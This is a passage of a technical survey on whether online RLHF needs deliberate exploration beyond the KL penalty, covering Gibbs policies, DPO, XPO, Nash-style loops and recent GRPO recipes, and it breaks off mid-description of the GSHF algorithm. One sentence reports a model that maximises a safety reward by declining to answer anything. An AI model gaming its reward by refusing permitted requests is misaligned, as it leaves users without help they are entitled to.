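# Does online RLHF need exploration beyond KL regularisation? A survey of published methods

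## Online RLHF, the KL penalty and the problem of exploration

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model on judgements of its own answers. An annotator, either a person or another language model, compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training then makes responses like the chosen one more probable. Developers apply RLHF to a model that already writes fluent text and has had some supervised fine-tuning on example answers.

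In offline RLHF the set of comparisons is fixed. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual recipe: sample pairs of responses from the fine-tuned model, have people label them, fit a reward model (a function that scores responses) to the labels, and train the language model to score well. All the comparisons come from the model as it stood at the start. Online RLHF keeps collecting. The literature calls the language model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, and one round of the online loop goes like this:

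1. Draw a prompt.
2. Sample two responses to it, at least one of them usually from the current policy.
3. Ask the annotator which is better, and add the answer to the data.
4. Refit the estimate of what annotators prefer to all comparisons so far.
5. Compute a new policy from that estimate and start again.

Laboratories run the loop in batches. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, cite the developers of Claude and LLaMA 2 as working to a roughly weekly cycle. They collect new comparisons because a fixed dataset covers very little of the space of possible responses. Early in offline training, the learned reward tracks true quality fairly well, but it becomes less accurate as the policy moves towards responses unlike those in the data. Fresh comparisons correct the reward estimate for the kinds of responses the policy now produces.

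In online collection, the policy supplies the responses, so a response it never produces is never compared with another. Since 2023, researchers have proposed bonuses, second policies and other devices to steer sampling towards uncertain responses, including a new bonus in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). But Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that, under stated conditions, the randomness already present in training is enough without such devices. Whether it is enough in a given case depends heavily on the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point.

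### From comparisons to a policy

Most of the theory assumes the Bradley–Terry model. Every response $a$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $R^*(x,a)$, and the chance of winning a comparison depends only on the difference between two rewards:

$$P(a^1 \succ a^2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(R^*(x,a^1) - R^*(x,a^2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A response with a lead of 0.5 wins about 62 per cent of the time.

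Giving each response a single score ranks the responses, but a population's preferences may not form a ranking. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three responses and three equally common types of people. One type always prefers the second response to the first, another the first to the third, and the last the third to the second. Each type is indifferent about the other two pairs. Each of these preferences therefore holds across the population with probability 2/3, since one type is certain and the other two choose at random. The preferences form a cycle, so no assignment of rewards can reproduce them. The general preference model replaces rewards with a win probability $P^*(x,a^1,a^2)$ for each pair.

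Maximising reward alone would be a poor target even with a good reward model. Xiong and colleagues mention a model that maximises a safety reward by declining to answer anything. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_0$, usually the supervised fine-tuned model from which training starts. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the log-ratio between the new probability and the reference probability. The KL-regularised objective is

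$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,R^*(x,a) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0 \mid x\big)\Big].$$

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety in the output. A larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. Many papers write the penalty's strength as $\beta = 1/\eta$, and Xiong and colleagues use the letter $\eta$ for what is $1/\eta$ in this formula.

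The objective has an exact solution. For any reward function $R$, the best policy is the Gibbs policy

$$\pi_R(a\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(a\mid x)\,e^{\eta R(x,a)}}{Z_R(x)}, \qquad Z_R(x) = \sum_{a'} \pi_0(a'\mid x)\,e^{\eta R(x,a')}.$$

The policy $\pi_R$ multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor exponential in its reward, and $Z_R$ rescales the results to sum to one. Wu and colleagues point out that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the ratio of $\pi_R$ to $\pi_0$ always lies between $e^{-\eta}$ and $e^{\eta}$. Any response that the reference policy can produce therefore keeps a nonzero probability, but at $\eta = 10$ the lower limit is only about 1/22,000 of its reference probability.

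Under the general preference model, the objective becomes a game between two policies, each with its own KL penalty. The target is the Nash equilibrium, a policy that no opponent can beat on average once the penalties are included. This policy also has the Gibbs form, but the probability that a response beats one sampled from the equilibrium policy replaces the reward.

In practice $R^*$ is unknown and must be replaced by an estimate $\hat R$ from the comparisons so far. Greedy sampling draws from the Gibbs policy of $\hat R$ without adjusting for uncertainty. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026) call this a direct plug-in step in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*. The term "greedy" is a little misleading, because a greedy rule elsewhere in learning theory always takes the top-scoring option, while greedy sampling under a KL penalty remains random.

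Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model. Solving the Gibbs formula for the reward gives

$$R(x,a) = \frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi_R(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)} + \frac{1}{\eta}\log Z_R(x).$$

The last term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when Bradley–Terry takes the difference between two rewards. What is left is a loss on the policy itself, which for a winner $a^+$ and a loser $a^-$ is

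$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi(a^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(a^+\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi(a^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(a^-\mid x)}\right).$$

In DPO, the policy's log-ratio to $\pi_0$ also serves as the reward estimate, so a single fit produces both the policy and the reward estimate. Online DPO repeats this fit as new comparisons arrive. Several exploration methods simply add one term to the DPO loss.

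### Regret, coverage and the eluder dimension

Theorists usually judge an online method by its KL-regularised regret, the total shortfall over $T$ rounds from the best achievable value of the objective:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t)\big).$$

Ignoring constants, the average shortfall per round after 10,000 rounds is about 0.001 if regret grows like $\log T$ and 0.01 if it grows like $\sqrt{T}$. The constants can be enormous, and for greedy sampling they contain exponentials in $\eta$, so a comparison must consider them as well as the growth rate in $T$.

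Sample complexity is the number of comparisons that a method needs before its policy $\hat\pi_T$ comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum:

$$n(\varepsilon) = \min\{\,T : J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi_T) \le \varepsilon\,\}.$$

With a complexity of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, halving the permitted error quadruples the data. With order $1/\varepsilon$ it doubles them.

Coverage is about where the data come from. If a policy $\mu$ generates the responses, a simple coefficient is

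$$C = \max_{x,a}\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\mu(a\mid x)},$$

and a value of 100 means that some response is a hundred times rarer in the data than under the optimal policy. Definitions differ over which policies go in the numerator. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, take the worst case over every policy in the class, and then compare coverage by $\pi_0$ with coverage by the best conceivable $\mu$. They call the latter coverability. It can be small when $\pi_0$ covers badly, and that gap is where they expect deliberate exploration to pay.

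The eluder dimension describes the set of reward functions that the learner considers possible. In some sets, evidence about one response settles the rewards of many others, and in other sets it settles almost nothing. Given the data before round $t$, the uncertainty about a response is

$$U_t(x,a) = \sup_{R_1,R_2}\frac{|R_1(x,a)-R_2(x,a)|}{\sqrt{\lambda+\sum_{i<t}\big(R_1(x_i,a_i)-R_2(x_i,a_i)\big)^2}}.$$

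The uncertainty $U_t$ is large when two candidate functions agree on all the past data but disagree about the new response ($\lambda$ is a positive constant that keeps the denominator away from zero). The eluder dimension is the sum of $\min\{1,U_t^2\}$ over $T$ rounds, for the sequence of data that makes this sum largest. When the feedback is comparisons, the difference in reward between the two responses in each pair replaces the single reward. Xiong and colleagues quote a bound for rewards that are linear in $k$ features, under which the number of times uncertainty can exceed a fixed level is at most roughly proportional to $k$. Wang and colleagues note that the dimension can be large for richer classes. This is a concern because the reward models used in practice are large neural networks.

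### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and their true rewards are 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, so the model almost never writes the best response. Suppose also that the third response has been compared only once, with the first, and lost. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this happens 31 per cent of the time despite its higher reward. Because the third response has one loss and no wins, a maximum-likelihood fit sets its reward to 0, the lowest value permitted. Suppose the other two estimates are correct.

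At $\eta = 1$ the Gibbs weights are $0.90\,e^{0.2} \approx 1.10$, $0.09\,e^{0.5} \approx 0.148$ and $0.01\,e^{0} = 0.01$. Greedy sampling therefore draws the third response with probability $0.01/1.258$, or about once in 126 rounds with one greedy draw per round. Assuming the estimates don't change until the third response is drawn again, the same calculation for weaker penalties gives the following.

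| $\eta$ | Share of the third response in the optimal policy | How often greedy sampling draws it | Shortfall in $J$ per round | Average total shortfall before it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | once in 126 rounds | 0.006 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 92% | once in 2,000 | 0.25 | 500 |
| 20 | 99.96% | once in 200,000 | 0.39 | 79,000 |

The third response's weight is 0.01 in every row. The wait lengthens because the second response's weight grows from 0.148 to nearly 2,000, which shrinks the third response's share of the total.

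A learner also loses more by missing the best response as $\eta$ increases. At $\eta = 1$ the penalty holds the optimal policy so close to $\pi_0$ that even a learner with perfect information would produce the best response only one time in fifty, and getting that response's reward completely wrong loses 0.006 per round. At $\eta = 20$ the optimal policy produces almost nothing else, and a learner stuck on the second response loses about half of the achievable value. Coverage by the reference policy also worsens, with the optimal policy giving the third response about twice its reference probability at $\eta = 1$ and 92 times its reference probability at $\eta = 10$.

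Real models share parameters across responses, so comparisons between other responses would also move the third estimate, up or down. Seeing the third response a second time is not enough to show that it is better than the second, because it wins only 62 per cent of comparisons between them.

Xie and colleagues proved a theorem about this difficulty for Online DPO. They use the term passive exploration for sampling directly from the current policy with no mechanism to encourage diversity. Their construction has two responses. For any $\eta$ above about 11.5, there is a reference policy such that, with constant probability, every policy Online DPO produces in its first $\tfrac12 e^{\eta/8}$ rounds stays at least 1/8 below the optimum. That is only six rounds at $\eta = 20$, but about 134,000 at $\eta = 100$. The obstacle is the reference policy's poor coverage, since an algorithm that deliberately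 tried both responses would easily cover them. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) gives the same exponential growth as a reason to abandon passive exploration. But the theorem concerns weak penalties and a reference policy chosen to be unhelpful, and it does not apply to the top row of the table.

### Five ways of choosing what to compare

Methods for online RLHF differ mainly in how they pick the two responses in step 2 of the loop, and in whether they alter the estimate used to pick them. The methods fall into five classes.

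- (a) Both responses from the current policy. This is passive exploration in its plainest form. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a typical case, Online AI Feedback, in which a language model labels two samples from the model in training. In the example above, two greedy draws a round would roughly halve the waits.

- (b) Reference-paired sampling, with one response from the current policy and the other from $\pi_0$. The reference draw produces the third response once in 100 rounds whatever $\eta$ is. It also costs nothing in the usual accounting, because regret counts only the policy under training. Xie and colleagues state that with weak regularisation, two draws from the current policy can fail to explore adequately even when $\pi_0$ has good coverage, and they use reference pairing for that reason.

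- (c) Selection among several samples. The method draws a handful of candidates from the current policy and sends the best one, or the best and the worst, to the annotator. Eight draws make a rare response about eight times as likely to appear. The selection rule may then throw it out: a rule that keeps the candidate with the highest estimated reward would discard the third response whenever a rival was present, while a best-and-worst rule would keep it as the presumed loser.

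- (d) Posterior sampling or an uncertainty-seeking second policy. Posterior sampling draws one reward function at random from those that are plausible given the data, and uses its Gibbs policy. If the draw happens to put the third reward at 0.9, that policy writes the third response 80 per cent of the time at $\eta = 10$. Xiong and colleagues instead let a main policy follow the current estimate and add a second policy, which they call the enhancer. The enhancer maximises uncertainty relative to the main policy, within a limit on how far it may stray from it. They reserve this for cases of poor initial coverage. With diverse enough starting data, they write, the reference policy can supply the second response.

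- (e) A bonus in the reward or the loss. The idea behind it is optimism, which means acting on a reward estimate raised where the data leave it uncertain. Either the raised estimate is right and the policy collects the reward, or it is wrong and the comparison corrects it. At $\eta = 10$, a bonus of 0.5 on the third response would take it from one draw in 2,000 to one in 14.

The bonus need not be a number attached to each response, which would be hopeless for a language model's output space. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) gives a common form for the methods of 2024:

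$$R_{t+1} = \arg\max_{R}\Big\{-\ell(R,\mathcal{D}_t) + \alpha\,\max_{\pi} J(R,\pi)\Big\}.$$

Here $\ell$ measures how badly $R$ fits the comparisons $\mathcal{D}_t$, $J(R,\pi)$ is the objective with $R$ in place of the true reward, and $\alpha$ sets the amount of optimism. Among reward functions that fit the data about equally well, the formula favours the one with the highest achievable value of $J$. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives an ordinary fit to the data.

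Classes (c), (d) and (e) are forms of auxiliary exploration because they all add a mechanism to steer the sampling. Reference pairing is a borderline case, since it needs no estimate of uncertainty and $\pi_0$ is already in memory for the KL penalty. Many methods combine devices. For example, the algorithm in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) compares a draw from the current policy with a draw from the previous one and also adds an uncertainty bonus to the reward. It belongs in class (e) because its optimism comes from the bonus.

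### What it means to depend on a device

A method may contain an exploration device without needing it, and "needing" can mean three different things.

A method depends on its device by definition if removing the device leaves another familiar method. Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), from Xie and colleagues, adds an optimism term of weight $\alpha$ to DPO. At $\alpha = 0$, it becomes Online DPO except for its reference-paired sampling. Similarly, setting the bonus to zero in the Bradley–Terry simulations of Wu and colleagues gives greedy sampling. This kind of dependence is a matter of naming and does not show whether the device helps.

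The proof of the XPO guarantee depends more strongly on optimism. It splits a policy's shortfall into two parts. The first is the error of the reward that the policy implies, which fitting the comparisons keeps small. The second is a gap in expected log-probability between the policy and the optimal policy, measured on responses from $\pi_0$, which the optimism term controls. Without that term, the proof does not bound the second part. A different proof may still do without optimism, as happened for greedy sampling under its own conditions. A lower bound such as the two-response theorem is firmer evidence, because it shows that a specific algorithm cannot succeed, however it is analysed.

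A method can also depend on its exploration device empirically, meaning that it performs worse when the device is removed and everything else stays the same. Keeping everything else the same is difficult. A comparison of XPO with Online DPO changes both the loss and the source of the second response, so a gain could come from either. To isolate the bonus, an experimenter would have to set $\alpha = 0$ and keep the reference pairing. The value of $\eta$ also matters. In the three-response example, even a perfect exploration device could recover at most 0.006 per round at $\eta = 1$, which is too small for a noisy benchmark to detect.

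## Training pipelines that rely on the model's own randomness

The first widely known RLHF system estimated uncertainty only to decide which comparisons to ask people for. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from human choices between video clips one or two seconds long. They fitted three reward predictors to resampled versions of the data, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and kept the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) expresses this disagreement as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of predictors that favour the first clip. With three predictors, this can only be 0 or 2/9, so the rule amounts to asking about pairs on which the predictors favour different clips.

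The rule picked among clips the agent had already produced and did not change what the agent did next. Christiano and colleagues found that on some tasks it led to worse performance than choosing pairs at random. Collecting comparisons throughout training mattered more. When they gathered all the comparisons at the start, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and the rallies went on indefinitely.

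Later work on language models kept the repeated data collection but dropped the disagreement rule. It also added the KL penalty, for reasons that had little to do with finding new responses.

### The original reasons for the KL penalty

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They list three purposes for the KL penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, and it keeps the policy in the range where the learned reward is valid. In their story-continuation tasks it is also part of the task, because people judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

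The first purpose follows from the definition of the divergence. Writing $H(\pi)$ for the entropy of the policy, which is a measure of how spread out its responses are,

$$-\tfrac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) \;=\; \tfrac{1}{\eta}\,H(\pi) \;+\; \tfrac{1}{\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\log\pi_0(a\mid x).$$

The first term on the right favours varied output, and the second favours text that is probable under the reference policy. Ziegler and colleagues published samples from a model trained with no penalty and one trained with only an entropy bonus. Both models produced strings of disconnected words, so encouraging variety did not remove the need to stay near the reference policy.

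An entropy bonus is a standard way to encourage exploration in reinforcement learning, so this first purpose is the closest the 2019 paper comes to the later argument that the KL penalty provides exploration by itself. By 2022, this purpose was no longer part of the explanation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, says that divergence is penalised at each token (a word or piece of a word) to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives that reason. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) instead stresses variety, as Rafailov and colleagues do, because without the penalty the optimal policy would produce only the few texts with the highest reward. That argument concerns the finished model more than the data collected during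 training.

Ziegler and colleagues set $\eta = 10$ for summaries of news articles and about 33 for summaries of Reddit posts. They normalised the reward to a standard deviation of 1 over the reference policy's responses. If one response scores one standard deviation above another, the Gibbs policy at $\eta = 10$ therefore multiplies its relative probability by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Their trained policies did not get that far. In a test with a known reward, the trained policy still earned clearly less reward after two million samples than the best possible policy at the same divergence. Runs with the same penalty but different random seeds also ended at quite different distances from the reference, so for the story tasks they fixed a target divergence and let the penalty rise or fall to meet it. The policy that generates the data in a real run can thus be some way from the Gibbs policy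 that its $\eta$ implies.

They also compared online with offline collection, using 60,000 labels for each. People preferred the online model's summaries on 64 per cent of the Reddit posts (71 in the paper's introduction) and 65 per cent of the news articles. On the story tasks, with 5,000 labels each, online collection made no difference. Labellers chose the best of four responses, normally all from the current policy. To track progress, the team also gave labellers sets with two responses from the current policy and two from the original model, and added their choices to the reward model's training data. This resembles reference-paired sampling, although the purpose was evaluation.

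Ziegler and colleagues found that fully online data collection was hard to debug and made label quality hard to check, and they recommended collecting in batches. Ouyang and colleagues went further towards offline training. Most of the responses their labellers ranked came from supervised models, and only some came from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. The labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons.

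### Online and iterative DPO

DPO simplified the loop by removing the separate reinforcement-learning step. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built the simplest online version in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. At each step they sampled two responses from the current policy at temperature 0.9, used a larger model (PaLM 2-L) to judge which was better, and made a DPO update with $\eta = 10$. They presented each pair in both orders and averaged the scores, because a language model may favour whichever answer comes first. The loop does not estimate uncertainty, and the lower bound of Xie and colleagues concerns this kind of sampling.

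Human raters clearly preferred the result to offline DPO.

| Task | Online DPO better | Tie | Offline DPO better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 64% | 29% | 8% |
| Helpfulness | 59% | 21% | 20% |
| Harmlessness | 60% | 36% | 4% |

Offline DPO's performance improved at first and then fell sharply at around 3,500 training steps, while online DPO's kept improving. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting to a fixed set of responses written by another model. However, some of the online gain may come from the annotator, because the offline models learned from stored human preferences and the online models learned from PaLM 2-L's preferences. Two other losses gave similar results on the Reddit task, which suggests that the effect isn't specific to DPO.

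This loop can be improved without changing exploration. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) replaced the annotator's binary choice with a numerical score and reported better results than online AI feedback and online RLHF. They attribute the improvement to the richer feedback.

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) published an open recipe, *RLHF Workflow*, that works in larger batches. They did their own supervised fine-tuning of LLaMA-3-8B, then ran three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. In each round they sampled several responses per prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and ran DPO at $\eta = 10$ on all the pairs collected so far. They always measured the KL penalty relative to the supervised model.

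On AlpacaEval-2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers against a baseline's, the iterative model won 31.3 per cent of the time after a correction for length, compared with 22.5 per cent for offline DPO and 10.2 per cent for the supervised model. The gain over offline DPO was similar on Chat-Arena-Hard, where the score rose from 22.4 to 29.1. Scores on academic tests changed little, with grade-school mathematics rising from 79.8 to 80.7 and TruthfulQA falling from 61.8 to 60.4.

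Dong and colleagues could not afford human labels, so in every round they used a reward model trained beforehand on public preference data to judge the responses. New responses therefore could not correct that model's mistakes. The policy could learn only the preferences already in the reward model, and the benchmark gain shows how much better it learned them from its own fresh responses. The gain is weaker evidence about training in which people keep judging new responses.

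### Widening the pair without measuring uncertainty

The theory in *RLHF Workflow* also calls for Xiong and colleagues' enhancer, a second policy that seeks out uncertainty, but this loop does not include it. Dong and colleagues say they have no formula for this uncertainty outside linear models. They keep the general idea of making the two responses differ while staying fairly close to the current policy, and they describe several ways to do so.

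**Several checkpoints.** According to Dong and colleagues, Claude's developers drew the two responses for each comparison from versions of the model saved at different points in training. These versions differ where recent training has changed the model, which is not necessarily where the reward estimate is uncertain.

**Temperature.** The Llama 2 developers varied the sampling temperature between the two responses. A temperature $\tau$ divides the model's log-probabilities before sampling, so values above 1 flatten the distribution and values below 1 sharpen it. In the three-response example at $\eta = 10$, greedy sampling draws the underrated best response once in 2,000 rounds. If the temperature is applied to whole responses (a real model applies it token by token), that response appears once in about 400 draws at $\tau = 1.3$ and once in 40,000 at $\tau = 0.7$. Raising the temperature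 makes every rare response more likely, including nonsense that needs no further comparison.

The best sampling temperature also changes during training. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3 gave the RLHF-trained chat model the highest maximum reward across 10 to 100 samples, and that its developers had to readjust the temperature between rounds.

**Best-of-$n$ sampling**, also called rejection sampling, draws $n$ responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Llama 2's rejection-sampling step trained the model to imitate that response. A pipeline that collects pairwise comparisons can instead send it to the annotator as one of the two responses to compare.

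How far this moves the data has an exact limit. A response can win only if it is among the $n$ draws, so selection can multiply its probability by at most $n$. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives the resulting divergence from the original policy as

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is 1.2 for $n = 8$. By contrast, an exploration bonus of 0.5 at $\eta = 10$ multiplies a response's weight by $e^{5}$, or about 148. Dong and colleagues cite a run by Claude's developers in which the average ratio of new to reference probability exceeded $e^{25}$. Picking among eight samples covers very little of such a distance in a single round, although repeated rounds of training can add up.

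For their own runs, Dong and colleagues chose to pair the highest-ranked of eight responses with the lowest-ranked. They sampled half of the responses at temperature 1.0 and half at 0.7, and discarded pairs in which the two responses were identical.

This works rather well in the three-response example, partly by luck. With all eight draws at temperature 1.0, the underrated response appears for about one prompt in 250, and moving half the draws to 0.7 reduces that to one in 480. When it appears, the rule always selects it as the presumed loser, usually against the second response, and it wins more often than not. If its estimate had been 0.3, between the other two, but just as uncertain, the rule would have dropped it about 94 per cent of the times it appeared, because the first response would nearly always be present and have the lowest estimate.

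The rule ranks by estimated reward, and an estimate of 0.3 counts the same whether it rests on one comparison or a thousand. In a linear model the difference is easy to state. Let $\phi(x,a)$ be the features of a response and $\hat\theta$ the estimated weights. Best-against-worst looks for a large gap

$$\hat\theta^\top\big(\phi(x,a^1)-\phi(x,a^2)\big),$$

whereas uncertainty depends on how the feature difference compares with those in past data:

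$$\big\|\phi(x,a^1)-\phi(x,a^2)\big\|_{\Sigma_t^{-1}}.$$

The matrix $\Sigma_t$ accumulates the feature differences seen so far, so a difference along a direction that many comparisons have already covered adds little uncertainty. Two responses can still have a large reward gap along such a direction. This may even be the usual case after several rounds of best-against-worst pairs, since the rule keeps choosing pairs with large gaps in estimated reward.

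Dong and colleagues write that their choice has the same guarantee as the theoretical algorithm. That seems too strong, because the theorem assumes a second policy chosen by maximising an uncertainty measure that their practical version never computes. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* similarly criticises several papers for testing heuristic variants of the algorithms they analyse. It also counts online and iterative DPO as passive exploration, despite the selection step. Dong and colleagues later added an optional optimistic loss term to their public code.

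The published scores don't show how much the pair selection contributed, because the comparison with offline DPO combines the effect of fresh responses with the effect of choosing the best and worst of eight. Separating the two would require running the same three rounds with two random samples per prompt.

### Nash-style loops

In the game that the general preference model sets up, both players must supply responses. Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, takes one response from the current policy and the other from a geometric mixture of the current and reference policies. If the current policy is the Gibbs policy of some reward $R$, the mixture is

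$$\pi_t^{\,1-\mu}\,\pi_0^{\,\mu} \;\propto\; \pi_0\,e^{(1-\mu)\eta R}, \qquad 0 \le \mu \le 1.$$

The opponent is therefore the same policy under a stronger penalty. With $\mu = 1/2$ and $\eta = 10$, the opponent behaves as if $\eta$ were 5, and in the three-response example it draws the third response once in 355 rounds instead of once in 2,000. Nash-MD falls between drawing both responses from the current policy and drawing one from the reference policy. It uses the mixture to reach the equilibrium, but the mixture also makes the sampled responses more varied.

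*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) connected this approach with the DPO family through IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one. When both responses come from the current policy and a trained preference model labels them, optimising the IPO loss amounts to seeking the Nash equilibrium through self-play. The paper's variant, IPO-MD, takes its data from a mixture policy, as Nash-MD does. Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) and direct Nash optimisation instead use self-play, sampling several responses from the current policy and training on how often each one beats the others.

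None of these methods adds a term for uncertainty. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) describes Nash learning and its descendants as play under a fixed preference model, so, as in the *RLHF Workflow* loop, more play cannot correct that model's errors. It proposes a game in which one player answers the other's response, and both players' objective is the disagreement within an ensemble of preference models. The first player learns to avoid responses on which the ensemble is easy to exploit. This reuses the ensemble of 2017 for nearly the opposite purpose, since an optimistic learner would seek out uncertain responses.

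### KL coefficients in recipes of 2025 and 2026

Many recent open recipes train models to solve mathematics, science and coding problems. They replace the preference model with a program that checks the answer, so they aren't strictly RLHF, but they face the same problem of responses that the policy never samples. They also use the same KL penalty, though some developers have dropped it.

Most of these pipelines use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each prompt from a recent copy of the policy and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. Clipping limits each update by removing any further gain from raising a token's probability once the ratio of its new probability to its old one passes $1+\epsilon_{\text{high}}$. At $\epsilon_{\text{high}} = 0.2$, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before it reaches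 the limit. Several recipes raise that limit so that the probabilities of rare tokens can increase more.

*Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's first reasoning models, describes a direct test of an entropy bonus. Entropy fell despite the bonus when training on mathematics alone, but exploded with the same coefficient when code was added. Raising the upper clipping limit worked better in both cases. The Mistral team also tried a KL penalty relative to a moving average of the model's own weights, but found it simpler to adjust the clipping limit by hand. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports that when the upper limit, $\epsilon_{\text{high}}$, was set back to 0.2, entropy dropped to 0.03, which it describes as collapse.

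*TACLer* (2026) and *Aryabhata 2* (2026) have no KL penalty either. *TACLer* follows earlier work in claiming that removing the penalty frees the policy to improve without making training unstable. *Aryabhata 2* removed it because the policy and a reference model would not both fit in the memory of two H100 processors. Reference-paired sampling would add overhead in that set-up, because no reference model is already loaded to sample from.

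Other recipes keep the penalty. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to assist with peer review, sets $\eta = 10$ against a frozen earlier version of the model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses $\eta = 25$ in its GRPO baseline for small models trained from scratch, and $\eta = 1{,}000$ for a language model on grade-school mathematics. The baseline's penalty measures distance from the policy that generated the latest data, so it limits the size of each step but does not hold the policy near its starting point.

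| Recipe | $\eta$ | Penalty measured from | Device that widens sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | 10 and 33 | Pretrained model | None |
| Guo and colleagues, DPO | 10 | Supervised model | None |
| Dong and colleagues | 10 | Supervised model | Best and worst of eight, two temperatures |
| *Magistral* | No penalty | – | Higher upper clipping limit |
| *TACLer* | No penalty | – | Higher upper clipping limit |
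| *Target Policy Optimization*, GRPO baseline | 25 | Latest data-generating copy | None |
| *Aryabhata 2* | No penalty | – | Asymmetric clipping |
| *ReviewGuard* | 10 | Frozen earlier stage | None |

The values of $\eta$ are not directly comparable because the rewards have different scales. The recent entries are a handful of mostly specialised projects, so they don't show what the largest laboratories do. Removing the penalty corresponds to an infinite $\eta$, which matters for any proof that relies on the randomness the penalty provides.

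None of the recipes in the table has a bonus for uncertainty about the reward. The closest methods use the model's uncertainty about its next token. *Reasoning with Exploration* adds a term that strengthens learning at high-entropy tokens. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) weights the penalty by how certain the pretrained model was at each token, so the policy can change more where that model was uncertain. On addition problems, this worked better than the ordinary penalty. But token entropy doesn't measure uncertainty about the reward. A model may give similar probabilities to two phrasings that annotators have compared many times, or a high probability to an answer whose alternatives nobody has judged.

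The evidence also conflicts on whether training remains stable without the penalty. Contrary to *TACLer*'s claim, *Target Policy Optimization* reports that GRPO collapsed when its penalty was set to zero and the reward came only at the end of each attempt, with errors rising as training went on. The results may differ because those models were trained from scratch, whereas *TACLer* starts with a trained language model.

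## 2023 to 2024: second policies, posterior sampling and active queries

Practical pipelines rarely calculate how uncertain the reward estimate is. In December 2023, Xiong and colleagues added that calculation to KL-regularised training. They treated RLHF as a contextual bandit, in which the learner sees a context (the prompt), chooses an action (the response) and gets feedback only on what it chose. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe this as the first such analysis with the KL penalty in the objective, though the two papers share authors. Earlier theoretical work had mostly studied maximising reward alone, for which the best policy can be deterministic.

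### A greedy policy and its enhancer

Xiong and colleagues call their framework Gibbs sampling from human feedback (GSHF). It assumes that the reward is linear in $d$ known features, $R^*(x,a)=\langle\theta^*,\phi(x,a)\rangle$, where the vector $\theta^*$ has length at most $B$. Its main policy is $\pi^1_t$, and its enhancer, the second policy that seeks out uncertainty, is $\pi^2_t$. The uncertainty about one policy relative to another is

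$$u_t(\pi,\pi')=\mathbb{E}_x\big\|\phi(x,\pi)-\phi(x,\pi')\big\|_{\Sigma_t^{-1}},$$

where $\phi(x,\pi)$ is the average feature vector of the policy's responses. The matrix $\Sigma_t$ again accumulates the feature differences in past comparisons, here averaged within each batch. Round $t$ goes as follows.

1. Fit $\hat\theta_t$ to all comparisons so far by maximum likelihood, and take the Gibbs policy of the fitted reward as $\pi^1_t$. This is plain greedy sampling.
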